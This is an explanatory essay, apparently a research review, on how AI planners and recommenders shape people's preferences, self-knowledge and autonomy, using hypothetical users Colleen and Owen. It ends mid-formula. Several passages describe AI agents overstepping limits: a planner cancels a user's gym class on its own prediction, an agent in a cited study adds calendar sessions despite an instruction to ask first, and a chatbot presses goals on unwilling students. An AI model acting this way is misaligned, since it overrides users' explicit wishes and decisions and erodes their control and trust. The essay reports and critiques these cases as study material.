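The researchers then built COSHOP, a test in which an AI agent talks to a simulated shopper for up to five turns and recommends five items. The shopper picks one, using only the preferences it has formed by then. The test used 300 shoppers, 100 each for clothes, films and books. Each shopper had a target item taken from a real person's purchases or ratings.

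Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3 percent of the time when it received the shopper's full preferences at the start, but shoppers who had to form their preferences during the conversation ended up with the target 27.6 percent of the time. None of the five models tested exceeded 56 percent for clothes, films or books.

Missing information explains only part of the drop. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57 percent of the time when questions were enough to bring out every preference, but 27.7 percent of the time when some preferences needed examples or explanations. The models asked plenty of questions and showed examples, but none explained technical features, even though their instructions summarized the three types. About a fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked shoppers to confirm something they had already said.

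When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of its examples with complete ones, its success rate rose from 36 to 46 percent. Giving models the shopper's past ratings did not produce a similar gain. All five models are older than today's best models, which may explain their examples more fully and do better.

The simulated shoppers in COSHOP were in some ways easier to help than real people, since they needed only one example or explanation to form a preference and never changed their minds. Although Saracay and colleagues write about constructing preferences, every shopper had a fixed target from the start. COSHOP therefore tests whether an agent can help someone become aware of preferences the researchers have already set. It doesn't cover a shopper who learns about fabrics and decides to buy a different sweater.

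### When an agent chooses for people

Letting an AI make the whole choice may narrow what people experience. *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) compared people's choices with those of a generic agent, which knew nothing about the person, and a personalised one.

Their first study used the profiles of 1,000 American Facebook users. GPT-4o repeatedly chose between two pages that a user already followed, without being told that the user followed both. The personalised agent also received the user's age and gender, ten other pages they followed, and a summary of their posts. For comparison, the researchers picked one page from each pair at random.

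In the second study, 348 people each chose 10 to 15 films, books and podcasts from lists of 150. Agents running on GPT-5 mini then chose the same number from the same lists. This time the personalised agent used a summary of the person's ChatGPT history.

The researchers measured how unusual choices were by how few other people had made them or, in the second study, by outside popularity figures. They also measured how evenly choices were spread across topics, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with four topics available would score 1 by choosing equally from all four, but 0.41 by taking three-quarters of their choices from one topic and the rest from another. Finally, they measured variety by comparing the personalities of the pages' followers in the first study and the content of the items in the second.

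The table shows the effect sizes. A minus sign means that the agent's choices were less unusual or less varied than the human comparison.

| Study and measure | Generic agent | Personalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook pages: how unusual | −0.21 | −0.08 |
| Facebook pages: spread of topics | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| Facebook pages: variety of followers | +0.12 | −0.09 |
| Films, books and podcasts: how unusual | −2.20 | +0.74 |
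| Films, books and podcasts: spread of topics | +0.29 | No clear difference |
| Films, books and podcasts: variety of content | +0.29 | −0.18 |

The generic agent favoured popular choices in both studies, especially in the second. Personalisation reduced or even reversed this tendency, but it also narrowed the range of what each person got. For example, a personalised agent might skip the film everyone else is watching and choose twelve quiet family dramas for Colleen.

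The agents' choices were less unusual and less varied when they picked items one at a time instead of all at once, and when they worked from the person's earlier choices of the same kind instead of a general summary. A planner that fills Colleen's evenings week by week from last year's calendar would work in both these ways. But agents that saw earlier choices of the same kind were better at giving varied selections to people with varied tastes, particularly when they picked everything at once.

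These results don't show that anyone was worse off, because nobody had to watch the films and the researchers didn't measure whether people would have enjoyed the agents' choices more or less than their own. Someone who loves family dramas may be happy with twelve of them. But if the model of paired experiences is right, a narrower selection gives people less chance to find out what else they like.

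In the second study, some participants chose from lists that ChatGPT had sorted, in some cases to suit them personally, while others saw the items in random order. The order made almost no difference to how unusual or varied people's own selections were. In this setting, the narrowing came mainly from letting the agent choose, not from seeing its suggestions first.

### How conversation can help people discover their tastes

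Some people use a chatbot to get away from their usual choices. Yun and Lim (2025), in *User Experience with LLM-powered Conversational Recommendation Systems*, followed 12 people in South Korea who used ChatGPT for music recommendations for three weeks. Participants tried different approaches in the first week, then each designed a personal version of the chatbot, which they could revise a week later.

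Many participants designed the music recommender to help them explore. One told it only about a rock festival she liked, because she thought too much detail about her tastes would narrow the recommendations. Another used his love of Korean rock ballads to find similar Japanese songs. A third asked for music to suit an invented character instead of herself.

The conversations also helped participants put their tastes into words. One man couldn't describe the mood he wanted but could easily find a photo of it. A woman who mentioned feeling stressed got an instrumental track that calmed her more than she expected, and concluded that similar music might help again. Another participant knew which songs she liked but not why, until the chatbot described their genre, era and style. This also carries a risk, because she found some of its explanations so convincing that she accepted them as her taste.

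This is evidence that self-discovery can happen, but it doesn't show how often. All the participants were in their twenties and already used music recommendations every day. The study had no comparison group, and three weeks was too short for the novelty to wear off completely. The participants also kept diaries and gave interviews about their tastes, which may have helped them as much as the chatbot did.

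The study doesn't contradict the findings of Matz and colleagues, because its participants used AI differently. They told the chatbot what kind of surprise they wanted, listened to the songs and decided what they thought of them. In Matz and colleagues' study, the agents made the selections, and people had no chance to react to them. If Colleen asks her planner for three unfamiliar ways to spend a Thursday and then tries one, she is using AI more like the music listeners did.

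### From sweaters and songs to time and money

The experiments so far have involved noises, fictitious goods, sweaters, films, books and music. They show that people often lack clear preferences at first, that examples, explanations and hard choices can help them form some, and that agents can narrow a selection. None tracked whether people who used an AI planner for their time or money came to know their priorities better or worse, so any conclusion about Colleen's calendar or budget is an inference.

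The inference is strongest for small decisions that come up every week. Colleen can try studying before work for a fortnight and then go back to evenings, much as someone can try a new kind of music. She will need longer than a listener does, because a song takes three minutes and a weekly schedule takes a week. She may also learn less from seeing a sample week on a screen than a shopper learns from a picture of a sweater, since the sample can't show how tired she will be by Thursday.

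Learning by choosing works less well for large decisions. Colleen can't buy a car ten times to learn how much she values it, and she will probably retire only once. Delaney and colleagues expect people to learn least from rare and expensive choices like these. A planner could do the most good here by explaining what other people in her position came to regret, but nobody has shown that this works as well as experience.

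People can test some questions about money with small changes. Colleen always eats out with her brother on Fridays, so she may not know how much of her pleasure comes from his company and how much from the restaurant. Cooking at his apartment for a few Fridays would help her find out, and might free up money for the car without her giving up any evenings with him.

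## Deciding for yourself and accepting a prediction about yourself

Colleen can find out whether she likes studying in the morning by trying it, but whether she will study next Wednesday depends partly on what she decides. A planner with a year of her records can predict whether she will, and may be right more often than she is. But if she simply accepts the prediction, she may never decide whether to study.

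### Two ways to answer the same question

Owen, the nurse in Leeds, also lets his planner manage his calendar. He has a place in a gym class every Friday at six, but went to only three of the last 20 classes. The planner predicts that he will not go this Friday and removes the class.

In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), the philosopher Richard Moran distinguishes two ways of answering a question about yourself. You can treat it as a theoretical question and look for evidence, as you would about anyone else, or treat it as a practical question and settle it by making up your mind. If Owen counts his past Fridays, he gets the theoretical answer that there is a 15 percent chance he will go. If he thinks about his sore back, his early shift and how he feels after a class, and then decides to go, he has a practical answer. He knows what he intends to do without checking any records.

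Moran thinks people know many of their own attitudes in this second way. If someone asks whether you believe it will rain, you think about the clouds, not your psychology. He contrasts this with a patient in psychoanalysis who accepts, on good evidence, that she resents someone, but finds nothing to resent when she thinks about that person. She may be right, but she knows her resentment only as an outsider would, which Moran calls estrangement.

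He also discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop and then finds himself near a gaming table. The gambler can treat his resolution as a fact about himself and ask how likely it is to hold. Given his history, the odds may be poor. But while he is working out the odds, he is not deciding whether to gamble. He would also be foolish to ignore his history, so he needs both to estimate the odds and to decide.

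Owen's planner answered the theoretical question of whether he would go to the class, then treated that as an answer to the practical question of whether he should. By removing the class, it also made its prediction come true. Owen has now attended three classes in 21 weeks, or 14 percent, which makes next Friday's class look even less worth keeping.

### What the records don't contain yet

The planner's prediction can be accurate and still be a bad reason to cancel. Suppose that on 15 of the 20 Fridays, Owen never made up his mind and went home after work. On the other five he decided at breakfast to go, and he went on three of them. His chance of going is therefore 15 percent before he has thought about it and 60 percent once he has decided to go.

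Say a class is worth £10 to him, and the gym charges £3 if he misses one he has booked. Going by the 15 percent, keeping the place is worth

0.15 × £10 − 0.85 × £3 = −£1.05,

so the planner should cancel. Once he has decided to go, keeping it is worth

0.6 × £10 − 0.4 × £3 = £4.80.

More data about past Fridays would not tell the planner which figure to use, because Owen has not made this Friday's decision yet.

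The 60 percent should matter to Owen too, since it means he didn't carry out two of his five decisions. He can pack his gym bag the night before or promise a colleague a lift, which is a mild commitment device. He is then using the evidence to help him carry out his decision, instead of using it as a substitute for deciding.

### Where outside evidence is better

One objection is that people often don't know their own minds. In an experiment from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right, and only 12 percent chose the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it.

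People can also be wrong about simpler things. The British Psychological Society describes a study of people with insomnia who overestimated how long they took to fall asleep. Seeing readings from an actigraph, a device that measures movement, corrected their estimates and made them less anxious about sleep.

Moran can accept all of this because he doesn't claim that people are good at explaining or predicting their own behaviour, and how long someone took to fall asleep last night isn't something they decide. The two sides are mostly right about different kinds of self-knowledge.

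| Owen's question | Kind of self-knowledge | What answers it best |
|---|---|---|
| How many classes will I attend this winter? | Predictive | His records, adjusted for anything that has changed |
| Could I plan my own training? | Knowledge of his ability | A few weeks of trying without the planner |
| How much does exercise matter to me, compared with sleep? | Evaluative | Experience of both, and then a decision |

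The last row is the hardest, because Owen can be wrong about whether he enjoys the class, and his records may contain clues. But suppose he knows exactly how the class and the extra sleep make him feel, and still can't say which matters more. More evidence about himself may not help. He has to choose, and his choice partly creates the priority that a planner could later infer from his records.

A planner may also base its predictions about you on data about other people. According to *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), the philosopher Casey Doyle objected in 2024 to relying on such predictions for knowledge of your own mind. One of Doyle's examples is the Halo, an Amazon wristband that estimated its wearer's emotions from their tone of voice. It would be strange to announce, on the evidence of your wristband, that you are angry. Doyle argues that such reasoning, from a group to one of its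 members, ignores that what you believe and intend is up to you.

Brown replies that the objection applies only to people who accept a prediction at face value. Someone deciding whether to have a child can sensibly ask how similar people have found parenthood, and then weigh the answer with everything else. Similarly, if Owen learned that most nurses on his shift pattern give up evening classes, he could ask why and whether their reasons apply to him. He would go wrong only if he concluded that he must have given up too.

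### When people adopt a system's account of them

People sometimes accept what a system reports about them without questioning it. In *Placebo Sleep Affects Cognitive Functioning*, Draganich and Erdal (2014) ran two studies, with 164 participants in all, in which they gave people invented sleep readings and then tested how well they could think. Participants first reported how well they had slept. The researchers then told one group that it had spent 28.7 percent of the night in REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, and that this was above average. They gave another group a below-average figure of 16.2 percent.

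In one test, participants listened to numbers and added each one to the number before it. Those who believed they had slept badly got 44 percent right, and those who believed they had slept well got 70 percent, according to Scientific American's *An Unusual Cure for Not Enough Sleep*. Their own reports of how well they had slept made no difference. In the second study, the scores were 52 and 64 percent.

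PsyPost's *Think positively about sleep by all means* objects that the researchers never measured how long people had slept, and calls the differences small. A gap of 26 points is not small, and random assignment should have spread the good sleepers fairly evenly, though perhaps not perfectly with groups of this size. The gap also shrank by more than half in the second study. We can therefore be more confident that false readings affected people than about how large the effect was. *Manipulating sleep duration perception changes cognitive performance* (2020), an exploratory analysis of 16 people, also reported an effect. The clock they woke to ran fast, slow or normally, so it could mislead them about whether they had been in bed for five hours or eight.

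A system can also change how people read their own feelings. In *On Being Told How We Feel* (Hollis and colleagues, 2018), 64 people saw data from a sensor that measured electrical activity in their skin, which rises when they sweat slightly. The researchers presented the data to some as a sign of being "alert and engaged", to others as a sign of being "stressed", and to the rest without a label. The labels significantly changed what people thought they were feeling. Many had ways of testing whether the system was right but deferred to it anyway, and some overrode their own judgment because they believed it could detect emotions they were unaware of.

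People sweat from excitement as well as stress, so neither label was obviously false. Calendar records are similarly ambiguous. If Colleen skips three study evenings, her planner could describe her as overcommitted or as losing interest in accounting, and she might come to feel the way it described her.

An advertisement can act as a label even when it doesn't describe the person. *An Audience of One* (Summers, Smith and Reczek, 2016) reports four studies of ads that people believed companies had chosen for them. In one, described in Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016), 188 students browsed the internet for ten minutes and then all saw the same ad for "refreshingly sophisticated" food at an invented restaurant. Students who were told that the ad was based on their browsing were more likely to think it implied that they had sophisticated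 tastes, and more interested in buying a coupon. Students who were told that it was based on their age and gender were no more interested than students who were told nothing.

In another of these studies, people who saw a targeted ad for an environmentally friendly product were then more likely to donate to an environmental cause. Ads for outdoor products had no effect on people with no interest in the outdoors. Summers and colleagues conclude that people adopt a label only if it fits their past behaviour at least moderately well. This should protect Colleen from absurd descriptions of herself, but she could still adopt a plausible one that is wrong.

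None of these experiments involved a planner, and the sleep experiments relied on deliberate deception. A planner could have similar effects even when it reports its honest estimate. If Owen hears every week that he is unlikely to exercise, he may start to think of himself as someone who doesn't, and make fewer of those decisions at breakfast.

The effect may be weaker for people who are not trying to learn about themselves. *On Being ‘Fitter, Happier, and More Productive’* (Hollis, 2018) describes a survey of 188 people. Of those who wanted technology to track their use of time, 79 percent mainly wanted to reach a goal or improve. People who wanted to track stress or mood more often wanted to understand themselves. But a person who only wants a better schedule may also be less inclined to question what the planner implies about them.

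### Control and self-understanding can conflict

Brown's paper is about social media feeds, but its account of authenticity, or being true to yourself, also applies to planners. Authenticity, on this account, has two parts. The first, which Brown takes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, is acting on desires that you endorse when you think about them. A lawyer who chose her career to please her parents but deep down wants to paint falls short of this by practicing law. The second part is understanding yourself well enough to know which desires you endorse.

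Feeds do badly on the first part because they rely on behaviour. Someone who stops at a video for twelve seconds may enjoy such videos, think them a waste of time, hate this one, or be talking to their spouse. Brown also cites an experiment in which people could set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. Without being paid to, 78 percent set limits and kept them through the final weeks, and average screen time fell by 22 minutes a day. Their earlier behaviour was evidently a poor guide to what they wanted for themselves.

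Yet feeds can help with the second part. Brown describes Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines. The recommendations gave her a reason to ask whether she was bisexual, but didn't settle the question for her.

They can just as easily mislead. In one of Brown's invented cases, a progressive Muslim woman called Farah sees a stream of posts aimed at conservative Muslims, concludes that she must be behaving like one, and starts avoiding her conservative relatives. In fact, the system chose the posts because of where in London she lives. She would have understood herself better if she had known that.

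Giving people more control is the obvious way to make their feeds fit their considered wishes, but House would probably never have seen the recommendations that made her think if she had specified everything she wanted to watch. Brown accepts that this conflict is real but argues that designers can reduce it, for example by having a system point out a pattern and ask whether the user wants more of the same.

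Colleen could face the same conflict. Suppose her calendar shows that she keeps almost every appointment with another person and skips half of those she makes with herself. If she has told her planner to follow her instructions without comment, it won't tell her this. If the planner points out the pattern, she still has to work out what it means. She may value company more than she thought, or she may only need someone to be expecting her in order to show up.

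### Does using an assistant reduce autonomy?

The philosopher John Danaher took up this question in *Toward an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), before assistants ran on large language models. He treats using an assistant as outsourcing some of one's everyday thinking to software. Critics had argued that this weakens people's minds, takes away their freedom and autonomy, and damages their relationships. Danaher finds some of these concerns legitimate, but none of them a decisive objection. A lot depends on whether the activity is worth doing for its own sake or only for its result. On that view, Colleen loses little by handing over her electricity bill, but might lose something by handing over the choice of her brother's birthday present.

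In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argues that autonomous people need the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation.

An AI planner can help with one of these conditions and harm another. Colleen can carry out more complicated plans with it than she could alone, but her own abilities may fade. It may find her a course she had never heard of, but it also removes options, as when Owen's gym class disappeared before he had thought about it. Independence depends most on the provider. If the hospital that employs Colleen tilts her planner toward overtime, she may have more free evenings than before and still be less autonomous, because the hospital's aims are shaping her week without her knowledge.

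An AI planner makes Colleen a new proposal every Sunday and can use each refusal to predict what she is likely to accept, whereas a friend who thinks she should work more will usually say so once or twice. Friends, employers and advertisers influenced people's plans long before AI, so the problem must involve more than influence alone.

### Is approving a plan the same as making it?

If Colleen reads a proposed plan for her week and clicks "accept", she might reasonably claim that the plan is her own decision. People often make something their own by approving it. A solicitor may draft a will that the client could never have written, but the will still expresses the client's wishes about who gets the house. Some investors approve every trade their financial adviser proposes, while others let the adviser trade without asking, and both kinds of investor chose their arrangement.

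These comparisons work best when the person has already decided what matters. The solicitor asks who should inherit before drafting anything, and the manager has decided to visit Cleveland before the assistant looks at flights. In the British debt trial, too, everyone was trying to pay as little interest as possible, so people who left the program's payments unchanged gave up very little by not working out the payments themselves.

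Approving a plan means less when the planner has already decided what matters. Suppose Colleen has ten free hours a week and would accept any plan that gives two to five of them to study. Her planner proposes two, and she accepts. She would also have accepted four, which is what she would choose on reflection. She would have rejected one hour or six, but the planner chose the number from within her acceptable range. The more plans she would accept, the more of the decision she leaves to whoever writes the draft.

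When Colleen plans alone, she asks herself how much she wants to study, but when she reviews a proposal, she is more likely to ask whether anything is wrong with it. If she asked herself how much she wants to study before approving the plan, approving it would be as much her own act as making it. But she doesn't have to ask, and she has little reason to if the plan looks reasonable.

A human assistant's draft has the same power, but the assistant may hear the reluctance in Colleen's voice or remember that she was miserable the last time she worked three late evenings. A financial adviser may be a fiduciary, legally bound to put her interests first, which ChatGPT is not. Colleen can ask any of them for their reasons. She can't be sure that a planner's stated reason produced the plan, but the shoppers with the stockings show that people's explanations have the same weakness.

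A rough test of whether Colleen decided how to spend her week is whether she could explain it to a friend. "My assistant put it there" is a good explanation for a dentist's appointment at three. If she gives the same explanation for working late three nights in a row while her course falls behind, that suggests she approved the week without deciding anything.

Approval can also fail more simply, when people approve something that doesn't match their decision. In Yang's experiment, some people sent a letter suspending their imaginary investment although they still wanted to cancel it. They had approved the letter, and in real life they would be responsible for it.

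### Editing, confidence and ownership

People who accept AI output unchanged also tend to feel less ownership of it. Sarah Baldeo, a doctoral student at Middlesex University, reported this in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Reliance and Executive Function Attenuation* (*Technology, Mind, and Behavior*, 2026). Baldeo asked 1,923 working adults in the United States and Canada to use AI for tasks such as ranking competing projects or revising a plan after a new constraint appeared. According to AfroTech's *Study finds more reliance on GenAI is linked to lower confidence*, Baldeo recruited them through professional networks, online forums, LinkedIn and direct invitations, and let them use any language model however they liked.

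According to UDLAP Observatorio Global's *Letting AI Do Your Work Erodes Your Confidence*, people who accepted AI suggestions with few changes reported less confidence in their own reasoning and less ownership of their ideas than those who changed more. Participants relied on AI most for complicated planning, the work that Colleen hands over. They trusted their own judgment more on questions about their identity. This is encouraging, but a weekly plan can settle questions about someone's priorities without looking like a question about identity.

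The data don't establish the headline claim about eroded confidence. Participants chose how much to edit, so people already unsure of their reasoning may have edited less. Experience could also explain both results, since senior workers overrode AI more often and were more confident.

A made-up example shows how large this second effect could be. Suppose 1,000 experienced workers rate their confidence at 8 out of 10, 1,000 newer ones rate theirs at 5, and editing has no effect on anyone's confidence. If 80 percent of the experienced workers edit heavily but only 30 percent of the newer ones do, the heavy editors will average 7.2 and the others 5.7. A survey would show a gap of 1.5 points, even though using AI changed nobody's confidence.

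The ratings were also self-reported, so someone who takes pride in thinking independently may report both more editing and more confidence. The study does establish that the two go together in a large group of workers who volunteered. In a press release about the study, ID Quotient Advisory Group suggests that AI may help people most as a thought partner. That may be true, but the correlation can't prove it, just as it can't prove the harm.

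An experiment supports part of the claim more firmly. In *Relying on AI at work reduces self-efficacy, ownership, and meaning*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared different ways of using AI among 269 people, then surveyed 270. According to Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness*, they measured how much people felt the result was theirs, how purposeful they found the work, and how confident they were that they could complete it without AI. Relying on AI lowered all three, and actively collaborating with it lessened the effects.

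Believing that AI did the work may be enough to change how people feel about it. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes a study in which Dutch and American participants found the task less meaningful and put in less effort when a slogan was labelled as AI-made. These effects were small, and most people care less about a slogan for someone else than about how they spend their own week.

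A person can also feel that a plan is theirs without having decided what is in it. Colleen could move one study evening from Monday to Tuesday, feel that she had planned the week herself, and never ask whether she wanted the six hours of overtime scheduled that week.

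## Designs that keep the person involved

Letting Colleen edit her plan gives her a chance to think about it, but doesn't make her do so. Researchers and companies have tried prompting people to think before they see a plan, while they write their own, just before the planner acts, or weeks later. These prompts all take time, and saving time is a large part of why people use a planner.

### Deciding before seeing the plan

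A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick decision and gets the person to think, such as a checklist a doctor completes before settling on a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such functions on 199 people in the United States.

Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested an answer and explained it, but got the ingredient wrong in a quarter of the meals. In the ordinary designs, the suggestion appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, people had to answer first and could then change their answer, or had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

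| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong ingredient | | 64% | 48% |

The three forcing designs helped people resist the AI's bad suggestions, but on meals where the AI suggested badly, these people still did much worse than people who had no AI. The designs worked about equally well, so answering before seeing the AI's suggestion may be no better than having to wait for it.

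Forcing gained 19 points when the AI was wrong but only one point overall. For that to happen, people must have done about five points worse when the AI was right (67 instead of 72 percent). This is a rough calculation, and five points could be due to chance. If the loss is real and every meal matters equally, forcing pays only when

19p > 5(1 − p),

where p is the share of suggestions that are wrong. That puts p above about 21 percent. Owen's planner made mistakes in 2 percent of weeks before his job change and 10 percent afterwards, so he would do better to save this step for decisions where a mistake is unusually likely or expensive.

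People who liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that relies on user ratings may drop the steps that help most. People who enjoy hard thinking seemed to benefit more from forcing. When the AI was wrong, they got the whole answer right 11 percent of the time with forcing and 2 percent without it. Everyone else got it right 6 percent of the time with forcing and 3 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. But both groups improved by about the same amount at finding the ingredient.

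Forcing is meant to reduce automation bias, and the experiment didn't test whether people learned. Gajos and Mamykina found in a similar task that choosing first did not help people answer later questions on their own. So estimating first might help Colleen catch more of her planner's mistakes without making her better at estimating.

### Comments on the person's own plan

An assistant can also leave the planning to the user and comment on the result. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with ordinary recommendations. They asked 21 people, most of them experienced investors, to choose from 31 funds for an imaginary cautious 40-year-old.

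Each participant used two assistants, both running on GPT-4o. One recommended funds to buy or sell at the press of a button. The other asked people to write down what they planned to trade and why, then returned their text with comments in bold about risks and gaps. The researchers instructed the second assistant not to recommend particular funds.

| | Comments | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 17.5 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
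| Funds people looked at | 19.7 | 12.9 |
| Felt confident in their decision | 67% | 86% |
| Felt satisfied after seeing the results | 67% | 43% |
| Said the assistant gave them new insights | 52% | 67% |

Commenting is meant to keep people reasoning about the whole plan, and those who commented did look at more funds. They also spent about nine more minutes, nearly all of it writing.

It is much less clear that they invested better. After the comments, people added an average of 3.0 countries to their portfolios, compared with 2.3 after recommendations. But they spread their money across industries slightly better after recommendations. These differences are small compared with the variation between people, and Reicherts and colleagues ran no significance tests. The satisfaction ratings also depended on fund prices that the researchers had invented.

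Participants were evenly split on which assistant they preferred. A follow-up paper, *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), suggests that early recommendations can help people get started but may also anchor them, so they stop looking for their own answer. Someone who has never made a budget may need that start, much as the shoppers in the COPREF study needed examples or explanations before they could say what they wanted. Colleen has made budgets for years, so she can write one first and then ask for comments.

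### When talking about a mistake strengthens it

Writing out a plan can backfire if the plan rests on a false belief. Suppose Colleen says she isn't paying off her credit card because she thinks carrying a balance raises her credit score. A planner that politely discusses her reasoning could leave her more convinced.

In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) tested this kind of conversation. Participants rated how strongly they agreed with common financial misconceptions, from −100 to 100. Some then talked to a chatbot instructed to correct a misconception they held, and others to one instructed only to discuss it. A third group wrote down their reasons for believing it, and a fourth did an unrelated task. The researchers counted a belief as entrenched if it became at least five points stronger.

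| Activity | Average change, compared with the unrelated task | Beliefs entrenched |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated task | | 10.8% |
| Writing down reasons | No clear change | About 20% |
| Chatbot that discussed | No clear change | 27.6% |
| Chatbot that corrected | 49 points weaker | No clear difference from the unrelated task |

GPT-4o's inconsistency may explain part of this. When the researchers asked it about the same statements several times, it sometimes agreed with a misconception and sometimes rejected it. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one might correct more mistakes without being told to.

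In another of the three studies, corrections still held ten days later, although people had moved toward neutral rather than to the opposite view. The chatbot's arguments weakened the belief by about 29 points less when they were pitched below a participant's financial knowledge than when they matched it. More advanced arguments worked about as well as matched ones.

All this concerns people's beliefs, which they may not act on. Similarly, the explanations in the British debt trial gave people no lasting advantage over practice.

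A planner that tries to change Colleen's mind also needs limits. It can correct her if she is wrong about whether a card balance helps her credit score, but there is no right answer to whether dinner with her brother is worth $60, and a persuasive chatbot could still argue her out of it. She can ask the planner to challenge her facts and sums but not her priorities.

### Morning plans and evening reviews

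Other designs have people think about their plans at different times of day. In *PITCH*, Abbas, Wohn and colleagues (2025) gave 12 graduate students a chatbot that asked about their plans every morning and came back to those plans in the evening. This could give people practice at noticing when they are falling behind and estimating how long things take.

The students reported improving well-being over the two weeks. But the study had no comparison group without the chatbot, and the reported results don't cover whether the students' estimates became more accurate.

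The students' conversations do contain the kind of thinking the chatbot was meant to encourage. According to *Having Lunch Now*, students reflected on how the day had gone in 22 percent of their evening messages, compared with 0.2 percent of their morning messages. They recognised something about how they worked or what they preferred in about 6 percent of evening messages, and resolved to change something in about as many. One student concluded that the day should have had an hourly plan.

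The conversations were short, about nine or ten messages each, but they happened twice a day. Students ignored the chatbot's last message in almost a third of the 336 conversations.

For half of the study, the chatbot picked a random goal each day, such as mindfulness or uninterrupted work. Students went along with its suggestions in 10.5 percent of their messages, compared with 6.6 percent in the other half, but they also refused more often (3.7 percent, compared with 1.2). The chatbot tended to press its goal even when a student was ill or overwhelmed. Abbas and colleagues report that the random goals felt authoritarian and that most students preferred the steadier version. An evening review of the plan she had made would probably suit Colleen better than one that promoted a habit she had never chosen.

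### Asking first or acting first

Asking for approval costs the user a decision each time, and as *Plan-Then-Execute* found, people often miss the flaws in what they approve.

Asking before acting also affects trust. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) showed 30 people fictional records of an agent's week of work. In one, a user tells the agent always to get confirmation before adding study sessions to the calendar. The agent asks on the second day, but on the fourth it adds a 15-minute session in a free slot without asking, then tells the user.

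Although the session was correct and caused no conflict, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent went from following the user's wishes to ignoring them. Trust rose by only 1.27 points when the agent started following them again. In one sequence, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, although participants considered the agent's final action appropriate.

The agent in the calendar example had broken an explicit instruction, so this doesn't show that people always want a planner to ask first. Someone who has told a planner to reschedule swims on its own could get just as annoyed if it kept asking for permission.

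A planner can also ask first without interrupting. Respondents accepted correct help that competed with the user's current work in only 27 percent of responses, but they accepted work the agent did overnight in 98 percent, even when it needed correcting in the morning. Colleen's planner could prepare a budget while she sleeps and wait until Sunday evening to show it to her.

Current agents are poor at guessing how much a user wants to delegate. Oh and colleagues tested 23 combinations of models and agent software on simulated users. The best model, Claude Opus 5, chose the user's preferred level of delegation only 52 percent of the time. Colleen is probably safer setting firm permissions herself, particularly for payments.

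### Making the user revise the request

Schrage proposes a stricter step called Reflective Escrow. The agent finishes the work but holds it back until the user revises the request by changing an assumption, a constraint, a trade-off or the standard for success. Rewording alone isn't enough. Schrage would apply this only to important conflicts and let most routine work go through. He reports no test of it in the working paper.

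The step is meant to stop people from approving proposals without thinking. Schrage also suggests measuring this with a deference rate, the share of proposals a person accepts unchanged. A finance chief who revises one of 17 recommendations has a deference rate of 16/17, or about 94 percent.

The other measures compare the planner's first proposal, the plan the person commits to, and what happens. Suppose the planner proposes two hours of study, Colleen changes this to four, and she ends up doing two.

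| Measure | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revision distance | First proposal and Colleen's plan | 2 hours |
| Commitment drift | Colleen's plan and what she did | 2 hours |
| Net drift | First proposal and what she did | 0 hours |

If the planner recorded only the net drift, its first proposal would seem to have suited her perfectly, when in fact she wanted something else and didn't manage it. The measures still don't show why. She may have been tired, or may have decided on Wednesday that two hours was enough. Schrage likewise notes that a high deference rate could come from an expert who trusts a good agent or from someone who has stopped paying attention.

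An obvious problem with Reflective Escrow is that the first request may have been right. People in the debt trial, for example, had nothing to revise, so they would have had to invent a change to get their answer. Schrage's sample instructions for an agent suggest a milder approach, in which the agent asks what has changed since the earlier commitment and, if nothing has, makes that clear. Schrage also concedes that constant deliberation could itself weaken people's agency, and that many will prefer agents that simply act.

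### A dashboard for AI use

Companies have begun to offer simpler records of how people use AI. Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) describes Reflect, a dashboard released in a test version on 9 July. It summarises a user's chats over the past one, three, six or 12 months, including when they use Claude most and for what. It occasionally displays questions, such as what the user wants to keep doing personally even if Claude would be faster. Users can also set quiet hours and break reminders, and can dismiss both.

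The dashboard could help Colleen notice that she has handed over more than she meant to. If she made her own budget in June and asked Claude for the whole thing in October, she might see the change in a summary. Using the dashboard takes little effort but means giving up some privacy. It leaves out incognito chats and conversations connected to health tools, but Anthropic acknowledges that sensitive conversations can still appear in general terms.

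One criticism is that the dashboard also encourages people to use Claude. Its tips on working with Claude, such as starting a project to avoid explaining the same background again, are useful but also make it harder to leave. Axios' *Anthropic's Reflection* points out that the feature uses Claude to help people decide when not to use Claude. Anthropic's announcement gives no results on whether people who see the dashboard use Claude less, more or differently.

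A summary of past use may not lead to much reflection. Akhtar (2026), in *Reflective Computing*, examined 134 interactive systems and found that only 12 helped people go beyond describing their experience. Akhtar picked the systems as notable examples, so the proportion may differ among ordinary apps.

### Judging a planner by later endorsement

Reducing Colleen's use of a planner isn't a goal in itself. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose asking whether people later endorse the path they took with an AI system, including the ways it changed what they want. They write this condition as

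D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε,

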